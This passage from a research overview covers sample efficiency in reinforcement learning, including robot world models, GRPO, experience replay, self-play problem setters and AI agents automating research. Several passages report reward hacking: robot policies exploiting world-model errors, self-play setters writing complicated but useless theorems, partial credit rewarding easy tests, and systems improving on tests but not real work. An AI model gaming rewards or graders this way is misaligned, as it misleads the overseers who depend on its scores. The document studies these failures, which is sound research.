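With the world model, each hour of recording replaced about 55 hours of practice in the first task, but only about five in the third. PPO did worse even with six to twelve times as many imagined steps. Policies trained only in the small model failed every attempt.

In the hardest task, a policy trained to copy demonstrations lifted the box in seven of ten attempts, too close to the other method's eight to show a real difference. In the cube task, an imitation policy pushed the cube near the goal in six attempts but never all the way in.

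There were also clear examples of model exploitation with the humanoid. In one imagined rollout, the policy moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into it. In another, the box slid towards a hand that was nowhere near it. The researchers ran these faulty policies on the real robot, recorded what happened, and trained the model on the results. Seven rounds of this supplied 4.4 of the 20.9 hours of data.

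The experiment also relied partly on conventional simulation. The humanoid's new policy sent commands to SONIC, which had learned in a simulator how to move the body and keep its balance. The new policy only had to learn from the world model what to do with the box.

### Rebuilt simulators or learned video models?

Researchers disagree about which kind of simulation will work best for teaching robots to handle objects. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, argues with "a high degree of confidence" for conventional simulators that reproduce real scenes. He argues mainly by analogy with language models, which first imitated human text and then became more reliable through reinforcement learning in software environments. Robot policies trained by imitation are also unreliable, and he considers it impractical for people to correct them on every new task.

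At PACT's rate of 63 minutes a task, one person could supervise training on 1,000 tasks in about half a year of full-time work. But the robot would still fail 17.5% of the time, so the strength of Vedder's objection depends on how much more correction a reliable robot would need. The analogy also has a weakness, because a simulated kitchen only approximates a real one, whereas a program can check a mathematical answer exactly.

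World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) offers evidence for training robots in simulations rebuilt from real scenes. The company's system records the robot, its surroundings and demonstrations of a task, reconstructs them as a simulation, and varies the objects, lighting and physics. World Labs reports that policies trained only in these simulations worked on several kinds of robot, and that simulated tests predicted which policies would do better in reality. In one example, a robot and its simulated copy packed a box using the same fixed sequence of movements, with closely matching results.

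World Labs describes this as learning with no real training data, though the reconstruction uses real recordings. The company has a commercial interest in the result, since in July 2026 it acquired SceniX, which developed the system.

Supporters of learned models reply that conventional simulators require people to specify too much. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) argues that software simulators aren't enough for complex or costly tasks, and that a world model can keep learning from real experience. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues trained a video model for tasks including routing ropes and sweeping piles of objects, which are hard to describe with hand-written physics. According to a Robohub article on the project, the model stays stable for more than ten minutes at 15 frames a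 second on one consumer GPU.

Learned models can also help choose between policies. Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* reports that the company's video model ranked eight robot policies in the same order as real tests did, based on more than 16,000 human evaluations. The study covered only one type of tabletop robot arm. Ranking finished policies is also an easier test of the model than training a policy in it, because a policy in training can learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

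Some developers of world models doubt that training on video alone is enough. At a July forum of six Chinese world-model companies, covered in Huxiu's *世界模型六小龙论坛* (2026), two speakers were 90% confident that models trained on video without physical information have a serious problem. Another expected touch to become the main difference between models of the physical world and video generators. A camera can't show how hard a hand is gripping a cup, and two grips that look the same may have different results.

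The two approaches already overlap. World Labs uses generative models to build its scenes, while XSoma looks up the exact height of the ground and uses its learned model only for the robot's movement. A similar mixture might suit a kitchen robot, with a conventional physics simulator for the cupboards and a learned model for the dishcloth.

Nobody has yet shown whether a learned model or a software simulator produces better robot policies from the same real data. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) ask in *World-Gymnast* whether training in a learned model can produce better real-robot performance than training in a software simulator. A fair test would build both from the same recordings, give each the same amount of computation, and compare the resulting policies on the same robot. It should include soft objects as well as rigid ones, since a result for boxes may not hold for T-shirts.

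## How does the cost of trials limit the training of language models?

Reinforcement learning can quickly make a language model better at problems it already solves some of the time, but the model learns almost nothing from problems it never solves. Nearly all a trial in maths or programming needs is computation, because it doesn't involve a robot or a slow simulator. It can still take a lot of computation, because the model may write tens of thousands of words and then learn only whether its answer was right.

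### One problem, eight attempts

Reinforcement learning from checkable rewards needs a set of problems and a program that checks the answers. For a maths problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For a coding problem, it runs the model's code on test cases. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of training as the dominant way to train reasoning models after pretraining, and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) as the standard algorithm.

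In GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

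Training then makes the two right attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so any mistakes in a right attempt also become more likely. As with any policy gradient, only averaging over many attempts removes this noise.

If only one of the eight attempts is right, its advantage rises to 2.65. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens in 92% of groups when the model solves a problem 1% of the time, but in less than 1% of groups when it solves the problem half the time.

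### What a pass or fail can teach

Information theory limits how much a model can learn from one attempt. Let p be the model's chance of giving the right answer. If the model sees the right answer, as in supervised learning, it gets −log₂ p bits of information. If it learns only whether its own answer was right, it gets on average at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits.

| Chance of a right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Most bits from a pass or fail |
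|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The first row is like guessing one word at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. Seeing the right word once gives at least as much information as 92,000 guesses that are each marked right or wrong.

A pass or fail result is most informative when the probability of passing is one half, and self-play between equal opponents keeps the probability of winning near that level. AlphaZero also uses search to produce a training target for every move, but GRPO has no such search.

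A language model may have to write thousands of tokens to get a single pass or fail, which provides at most one bit of information. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, estimates how this compares with pretraining. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, wrote about 12,000 tokens for each problem from the AIME, an American maths competition, so a pass or fail provided less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Pretraining provides a target for every token, worth about 3 bits for most of the run, so it offers at least 30,000 times as much information per token. If a long software task takes a million tokens, the ratio is at least three million.

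These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training. Ord also points out that much of the information in pretraining is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment. He suspects that reinforcement learning can still make a model very good at the tasks it trains on, but that the shortage of information will keep it from improving much at anything else.

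### Longer training or longer answers?

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two ways to spend more computation on a reasoning model: training it longer by reinforcement learning, or letting it write more before it answers. The data come from charts OpenAI published for its early reasoning models o1 and o3, tested on AIME problems.

| Increase in computation | Change in score |
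|---|---|
| 100 times as much for answering, o1 | About 20% to 80% |
| 100 times as much for reinforcement learning, o1 | About 33% to 66% |
| 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning, o1 to o3 | About 26% to 88% |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds a roughly constant number of points, but the increase adds only half as many when used for reinforcement learning as when used for longer answers. Ord therefore estimates that training needs 10,000 times as much computation to match the gain from using 100 times as much for answering.

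The early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total computation used for training because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in November 2025 that leading companies were close to this point and could make only one or two more jumps without greatly increasing the total.

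Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that this estimate depends on a few points from charts with no numbers on the computation axis. Ord's paper includes a version of the o1 chart with relative numbers, so the bigger weakness is that the training curves cover only two models from one company. The slope may also depend on the algorithm. In a study of much smaller training runs, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. A change that large would close the gap Ord found if it also held for models like o1.

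Epoch AI agrees that longer answers are often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already do. But reinforcement learning also makes some tasks possible that the earlier model couldn't do however long its answers were, and Ord's ratio doesn't account for this. Long answers also get cheaper. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard maths benchmark, took 43 million tokens in April 2025. In December 2025, a newer model needed 5 million tokens for the same score, at about a third of the cost.

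GPT-6 Astra's results in unfamiliar games show that models have kept improving since Ord wrote. It is unclear from the published results how much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning can produce large gains in a language model within tens of updates, though it would be very slow if only the amount of information mattered.

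A likely explanation is that the few bits in a pass or fail result are all about whether the model succeeded. Much of the information in pretraining helps a model predict the next word but has nothing to do with whether a proof is correct. Pretraining has also brought the model close to a good policy, so a small change in the right direction can make a large difference.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) show that a language model may need very little information from game results to improve its reasoning. They trained a four-billion-parameter model by self-play on three small games, using 400 updates of 128 samples each. Even if every sample came from a separate game, the wins, draws and losses would contain at most about 81,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. The model's average score on eight tests of maths and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

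Under this explanation, the information argument still holds for a model that learns from scratch. An untrained model couldn't learn English from pass-or-fail results, because it would hardly ever pass and has far too much to learn. Atari agents and AlphaZero started from random weights, which helps explain why they needed so many trials. Developers of language models often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns from examples similar to the target tasks. The model can then pass often enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

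The explanation also suggests that reinforcement learning should work better than training a model to copy its own successful attempts, since copying also teaches incidental wording. The evidence is mixed. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tested several methods on a model that proves theorems. The best one simply made correct proofs more likely, using only problems that the model solved at most half the time. It did better than a method that, like GRPO, compares attempts within a group, because that method soon made the model's attempts too similar.

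### Reusing old attempts

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses each attempt for one update and then discards it. Generating the attempts can take more than 80% of the computation, so reusing them could save a lot of computation.

*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* tests a simple way to reuse attempts. Some processors add attempts to a buffer, while others train on random samples from it without removing them. *RL Experience Replay* (2026), a summary of the paper, compares a standard set-up of six processors generating attempts and two training with one of five generating and three training. With a buffer, a seven-billion-parameter model used up to 40% less computation to generate attempts and was just as accurate on maths problems.

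The set-up with the buffer reused its data modestly compared with Atari agents. It trained on each attempt about 1.8 times, assuming the standard set-up kept all eight processors busy, while BBF, the model-free Atari agent, used each step up to 256 times.

Language models can't reuse attempts as often because their policies change quickly, and small changes in token probabilities multiply over a long attempt. If an update makes every token in a 1,000-token attempt 1% more likely, the whole attempt becomes about 21,000 times as likely. Training on old attempts has to correct for these changes, and the corrections add noise.

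The paper also derives how often to use each attempt:

average number of uses = √(μ / (ρ + 1/x))

Here μ is the compute needed to generate an attempt divided by the compute needed to train on it, x is the number of updates an attempt stays in the buffer, and ρ measures how strongly the attempts in the buffer depend on one another. If μ is 4 and ρ + 1/x is 1, the best average number of uses per attempt is two. If generating an attempt took four times as much compute and nothing else changed, the best average would be four.

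Choosing which attempts to reuse also helps. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) favours attempts with large advantages. If only one attempt in a group of eight is right, for example, it is much more likely to be reused than any of the wrong ones. The method deletes attempts after a fixed number of updates and includes fresh ones in every batch. It beat GRPO and simple replay on five maths benchmarks, with models of three sizes.

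A buffer can save time as well as computation. In *ReFlow* (2026), each attempt enters the buffer as soon as it finishes, so GPUs spend less time waiting for the longest attempts.

### Getting more from each attempt

More detailed feedback can also reduce the number of trials. If a coding problem has 20 tests, a reward equal to the number passed can carry up to log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits, compared with at most one bit for a reward based only on whether the program passes them all. Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few bits even from a very finely graded score. Partial credit can also reinforce the wrong behavior, such as passing the easy tests and ignoring the rest.

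An error message can provide much more information than a single numerical reward, because it may identify the line that failed. The model can use the message if it becomes part of the input for the next attempt, but then the model has to write another answer.

Some tasks need an environment that responds to the model, such as a website or a robot. A language model or video model could imitate that environment, which would reduce the number of real trials. Bailey and colleagues suggest, but haven't built, a version for robot control in which a language model sets the goals, a world model generates the surroundings, and a third model judges from images whether the robot succeeded. The policy could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the world model's.

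### Models that set their own problems

Self-play can keep problems at a useful difficulty without people writing them. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model both sets and solves coding problems. It writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model is then given two of the three and has to work out the missing one, which may be the output, an input that would produce it, or the program.

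The solver's reward depends on whether its answer is right. The setter gets no reward for a problem that the solver always solves or never solves. Otherwise, the setter's reward is the share of attempts that fail, so if the solver gets two of eight attempts right, the setter's reward is 0.75.

The researchers trained two models with seven billion parameters this way. The table shows their average percentage scores on standard tests and, for comparison, the scores of two models trained without self-play.

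| Model | Coding | Maths | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| The same model after self-play | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same model after self-play | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| ORZ, trained on 57,000 chosen maths problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

Practising on code raised maths scores the most, by 10.9 points for the general model and 15.2 for the coding model. But the general model ended up about level with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version its developer had trained to follow instructions, so much of the gain may come from abilities that ordinary training also brings out. Several models trained on maths problems chosen by people scored higher in maths, up to 45.8.

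Larger models gained more from self-play, which raised the average score by 5.7 points for a coding model with three billion parameters and by 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. On tasks like those it practised, the smallest model seemed to stop improving after about 200 updates, while the larger ones kept improving.

### Learning to reason by playing games

Liu and colleagues' model played tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game against itself. The only reward was the result of each game.

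Playing against an opponent that improved along with it helped a language model keep learning. When the model trained against one fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off. In self-play, it won 51% to 52% of games against a version of itself from 16 updates earlier, and its reasoning scores kept rising.

Self-play also needed a correction for unequal roles. The first player has an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so Liu and colleagues subtracted each role's average result from the player's result in each game. If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on the reasoning tests fell.

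The games helped much less when a model had already learned to reason. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from a larger reasoning model, improved only from 60.4% to 61.8%. Instruction training also produced similar skill at games without self-play. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the four-billion-parameter model won an average of 18.7% of games before self-play and 59.5% afterwards, while an instruction-trained model won 57.6%.

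### When the new problems stop helping

Self-play with invented problems can also make a model worse. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a method called R-Zero for 15 rounds on a model with four billion parameters. Its accuracy on maths problems peaked in round 4, levelled off and then declined from round 9.

R-Zero rewards the question setter most when the solver agrees with itself about half the time:

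reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

Here p is the share of the solver's answers that match its most common answer. R-Zero treats that common answer as correct, so if six of ten answers contain the same mistake, training reinforces it. Absolute Zero avoids this by running the code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites a study that found that collapse was the usual outcome when nothing filtered out poor problems or tied the reward to reality.

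R-Zero may also have run out of new material. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on each round's questions and answers, then checked how well it predicted the next round's. By round 3, the new text was no harder to predict than the old, one round before accuracy peaked. They suggest giving more weight to unfamiliar examples and stopping after two rounds in a row add little new material.

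Bailey and colleagues found a different problem in longer runs. If the setter's reward depends only on how hard its problems are, it learns to write problems that are complicated but useless. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, tries to prevent this with three copies of a theorem-proving model:

- The solver tries to prove 3,323 target theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It makes eight attempts at each theorem in every round.
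- The conjecturer sees a theorem that the solver hasn't proved and writes a simpler, related one for it to practise on.
- The guide scores each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. This score multiplies the reward for difficulty.

For example, if the solver proves a practice theorem in two of eight attempts, the difficulty reward is 0.75. If the guide's score is 0.4, the conjecturer's reward is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3.

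Without the guide, more than 80% of the practice theorems eventually had conclusions that joined several claims with "or", compared with under 10% of the targets. The solver could prove more of these theorems, but they helped it less with the targets.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full method | Solved the most target theorems |
| No guide | Slightly worse, with a projected final score of 65.5% instead of 67.1% |
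| Conjecturer not trained | Worse still, because the solver soon mastered its theorems |
| No guide, and conjecturer not shown the unsolved targets | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

The guide's benefit is small, since removing part of the data changes such projections by about 1.1 points. Showing the conjecturer which theorems remained unsolved seems to matter much more.

After 6.3 million attempts, the full method had solved more targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model nearly 100 times as large, could solve with four attempts at each. That is an average of about 1,900 attempts per target, including those spent on practice theorems. The result shows that a small model can make up for its size with many more trials, but not that it is better at proving theorems on the first try.

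In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) propose another way to avoid needlessly complicated theorems. They place theorems on a map, link similar ones, and choose practice theorems that cover the map more evenly.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

A higher score can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.

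Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem (its pass@1) from 1% to 60%. This looks like a new ability, but even before training, the model had a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256).

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites a study that found that ordinary training with checkable rewards often raised pass@1 but left pass@k unchanged for large k, and sometimes lowered it. If a model never solves a problem, it has no successful attempt at that problem to learn from. Training also makes the model's attempts more alike, so it may stop producing some rare solutions. Replay may reduce this loss of variety, since it improved pass@k more than pass@1 in the experience-replay tests.

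The main results for Absolute Zero can't show whether its models gained new abilities, because the researchers scored a single answer to each problem. The comparisons with instruction-trained models suggest that both Absolute Zero and SPIRAL mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

Self-Guided Self-Play provides better evidence of new abilities. Its method solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. This comparison favours self-play, because the researchers chose theorems on which the other method had failed, and self-play had eight million attempts rather than four million. But self-play also solved more of the full set than the original model did through repeated attempts without further training.

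The original model might have found the same proofs with enough attempts, in the sense that a random player could eventually play a perfect game of Go. Training that raises a model's chance of finding a proof from one in a billion to one in ten makes a practically impossible proof routine. GRPO alone is unlikely to produce that change, because in nearly every group of eight attempts, all eight would fail. Easier practice problems can help by giving the model successes to learn from.

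## Can new policies be found where trials are slow or hard to judge?

Trial and error can find new policies where trials are slow if the learner needs few trials or can run many at once, and if somebody can tell good results from bad ones. Mathematics easily meets these conditions because a computer can check a formal proof quickly and exactly, but politics rarely does. Researchers disagree about how much the fields between these two could benefit from better algorithms, simulations or the widespread use of AI systems.

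### How fields differ

| Field | Typical trial | Time to a result | How reliable the verdict is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Writing a proof and running a proof checker | Minutes to days | Exact for the theorem as stated |
| Software | Changing a program and running its tests | Seconds to hours | Good for whatever the tests cover |
| AI research | Training a model with one change | Hours to months | Good for the measured score, but a small model may mislead about a large one |
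| Laboratory science | Running an experiment | Days to months | Good after several repeats |
| Medicine | Running a clinical trial | Months to years | Good for average effects in a large randomised trial |
| Business | Launching a product | Months to years | Profit is easy to measure, but its cause is often unclear |
| Politics | Passing a law or fighting an election | Years | Poor, because nobody can rerun it and people disagree about the goal |

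These times are rough, and every field has faster and slower cases.

Noise can make a result hard to judge. Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 55%. Doctors need about 1,600 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hospitals can treat all 3,200 patients at the same time, but some trials, such as a company's launch of a product, can't be repeated that many times.

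More trials don't help if the score measures the wrong thing. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that were known to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Doctors had expected this to save lives, but more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. A drug's effect on heartbeats can be measured within days, while its effect on survival takes months or years to measure. A learner rewarded for suppressing irregular heartbeats would have quickly learned to prescribe harmful drugs.

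### A thousand trials of a month each

Suppose a learner needs 1,000 month-long trials and can run 100 at a time. If the trials are independent, they take ten months. If each trial depends on the result of the last, only one can run at a time, and they take 1,000 months, or about 83 years.

Tests of 1,000 chemical compounds from a fixed list are nearly independent of each other, so they can run at the same time. Reinforcement learning usually falls between independent trials and trials that must run one after another, because it alternates between collecting results and updating the policy. If each round took a month, DriveZero's 2,400 rounds of training would take 200 years, however many cars took part.

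Extra laboratories can make each round larger, but beyond a certain point a learner can finish much sooner only by needing fewer rounds.

### Mathematics: a quick and exact verdict

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. A $1 million Millennium Prize problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, a case the official problem statement allows. Guillen (2026) reports in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that the result came from an internal language model, and Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that it took 88 hours.

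Patel attributes the recent results in mathematics to persistence and the ability to connect ideas from many fields. As in self-play, a program working on mathematics can make many attempts without a person marking each one, because the rules of logic, like the rules of Go, provide a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

OpenAI's model was quite different from AlphaZero in other ways. It had already learned from human mathematics, whereas AlphaZero started with random weights. It also had no opponent, and people had posed its problem. If its weights didn't change during the 88 hours, the run was more like one very long AlphaZero search than like AlphaZero's training. Self-Guided Self-Play, in which one copy of a model writes practice theorems for another, is more like AlphaZero.

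A mathematical proof can be checked exactly only if it is written in a formal language. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results on October 6, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A proof checker rejects a step with a sign error, but people still have to check that the formal theorem matches what they meant.

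A proof checker also can't show whether a theorem was worth proving. Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or find important new fields of mathematics. Judging a new concept can take a century, as Patel discusses in an interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos. For example, Évariste Galois developed the idea of a group around 1830, and physicists made groups central to quantum theory about 100 years later.

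In *The End of Mathematics*, the mathematician Litt (2026) imagines a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics but progress still stalls. Litt doesn't predict this, but it could happen because proving more theorems isn't the same as understanding more mathematics. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) objects to asking only what will happen to mathematics, since the question treats mathematicians as spectators. If people continue to choose the problems, AI can still find new proofs very quickly, but the choice of what to prove will improve at a human pace.

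### AI research: a useful score but slower experiments

An experiment in AI research often involves training a model with one change and measuring whether it improves. This gives a number, as a game does, but it takes longer and uses much more computation than checking a proof.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures:

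| Task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Between August 1 and October 18, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure ability alone.

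Slow experiments probably don't explain the difference between 79% and 25%. A training run can last for weeks, but an agent can often spot a problem within minutes, and many tests of serving code are also quick. Serving code must be fast, handle many users and work with other systems, and a simple test may miss a failure in any of these. The coding tasks may also be harder.

The figures by task length don't settle this either, because they count the hours a person would work rather than the hours an experiment would run. A task counted as three hours might also involve a week of waiting for results.

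Slow experiments could matter more for choosing what to study. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning between January and August 2026. A company may not know whether a research direction was right until it has trained a full-sized model, which would leave few results to learn from. The agents may also have done little planning because researchers kept that work for themselves.

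People at OpenAI criticised the agents' research judgment in interviews, according to The Rundown AI. They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to that model.

Slow experiments can limit the gains from faster agents. Suppose an experiment takes four days to prepare and analyse and two days to run. If agents do the preparation and analysis ten times as fast, the whole cycle falls from 6 days to 2.4. If the experiment takes 30 days to run, the cycle falls only from 34 days to 30.4.

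At OpenAI, experiments don't seem to be the only limit. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents. That would be a strange choice if the team spent nearly all its time waiting for experiments.

### Will AI research follow mathematics?

Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The argument is that trying a huge number of small ideas would be more useful in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies care mainly about whether a new method works, while mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true.

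Patel gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers knew many of its underlying ideas before 2017, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that somebody could have invented it two years earlier. A system that kept testing combinations of known ideas might have done so.

There is some evidence that this has begun. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But it didn't run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

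The best reply to Patel is that progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to the rest of research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong. Naam extrapolates from these benchmarks and calculates that the best models in September should have had an 80% chance of finishing a task that takes a person 26.7 hours. The estimate from OpenAI's own work was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter.

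That comparison may be too harsh. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of them were, no system could succeed at more than 80%. Patel's argument also doesn't require agents to be good at every research task. Agents could speed up progress a great deal by testing more small changes, if results from small models usually hold for large ones.

### The Goodhart Singularity

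Patel's forecast extends beyond AI research to every field of human expertise. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research won't quickly lead to superintelligence in other fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. An AI system that improves itself inside a data centre could keep getting better at its tests without getting better at the work they represent.

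Reed starts from the claim that AI systems become good at what they practise. The internet holds vast amounts of finished code, but for most other work it holds descriptions and advice, with few records of people doing the work. Reed compares training on this material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

Reed thinks better sample efficiency can't fix this, because even a learner that needs a thousand times less data still needs some. Simulations can't fix it either, because if nobody in the data centre understands a task well, nobody can tell whether success in the simulation is real success. Even in software, maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark.

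Reed's second objection to simulation is that customers may not know whether they would buy a product until somebody offers it to them, so the information a simulator would need doesn't exist yet. He compares this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning for each game, but his plans stop being useful within minutes of playing against real opponents.

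The argument depends on how much practice in one task helps with another. A new task has no relevant data only if nothing transfers from other tasks, and people can often start a new job with no record of anyone doing it. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a pretrained model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game in very few actions. A commenter on Reed's essay adds that networks sometimes begin to generalise suddenly after long training.

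Reed considers whether automated researchers could invent an algorithm that learns almost any task quickly once deployed outside the data centre. He doubts they could tell which algorithm was best without testing the candidates on a varied set of real problems. They could generate thousands of games and simulated machines, but success in those wouldn't show that an algorithm could learn to run a company. His argument is therefore strongest for skills that depend on what particular people want, and weaker for those that depend mostly on logic or well-understood physics.

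### Pooling the experience of many copies

Reed concludes that companies will have to put AI systems to work throughout the economy to get the missing experience. This might not take long, because every copy of a model can learn from what happens to the others. A human negotiator who handles one deal every working day will complete about 10,000 in a 40-year career. If 100,000 copies of a model each handled one deal a day, together they would gain about ten careers' worth of experience every day.

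A model may need far more deals than a person does and still learn sooner, because it can collect them all at once. This is the strongest argument against expecting the need for practice to slow AI down for decades, and it holds even if sample efficiency doesn't improve.

Pooling also helps when results are noisy. If a health assistant suggests a new exercise plan to one person who then sleeps better, the plan may not be the cause. With 3,200 users, the company could give the plan to a random half and compare the two groups.

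Pooling can't make results arrive sooner. If it takes a year to find out whether a deal was good, the first 100,000 results still take a year, and ten rounds of improvement take ten years. Pooling also can't create more trials of a rare event. The United States holds a presidential election every four years, no matter how many copies of a model are available to advise the candidates.

There are practical obstacles too. Customers have to agree to share their data, which gives companies and governments with useful records a good deal of power. The copies have to try different approaches, or they will all collect nearly the same experience. And real people suffer the consequences of failures, which in a simulator would only waste computation.

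### Silver and Sutton's long streams of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in 2025 that AI was entering an "era of experience". They expect agents to learn from long streams of their own actions and results, rather than mainly from human text and short conversations. For example, a health assistant might track someone's sleep and exercise for months and learn which advice worked.

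David Silver thinks human data limits what AI can discover. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, illustrates this with AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake. Human raters might have taught a model never to play it.

However, the rewards in reinforcement learning don't have to come from human raters, even if the model starts with human data. OpenAI's model had learned from human text but still solved a problem that no person had solved. Human knowledge may limit a learner less when the reward comes from an exact test.

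Long streams of experience also take a long time to collect. An agent that follows one person for a year gets only one year of results, which may not show which of its suggestions mattered. Pooling the streams of many users would reduce both problems, but the agent would still have to wait for slow results.

An agent that keeps learning also has to avoid forgetting old skills. Sutton and Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton considers this forgetting "totally curable" using ideas from a training method he and Javed have worked on.

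### Ineffable Intelligence's bet on simulation

Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company trying to build agents that learn in simulations without human data. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe an agent that has no pretraining or human examples to imitate and learns from its own actions "in a world built to teach it". They hope it will rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go further. Both work for Sequoia Capital, which has invested in the company.

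Ineffable raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026 and has since hired three researchers who worked with Silver on AlphaStar (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Stanciuc, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, 2026).

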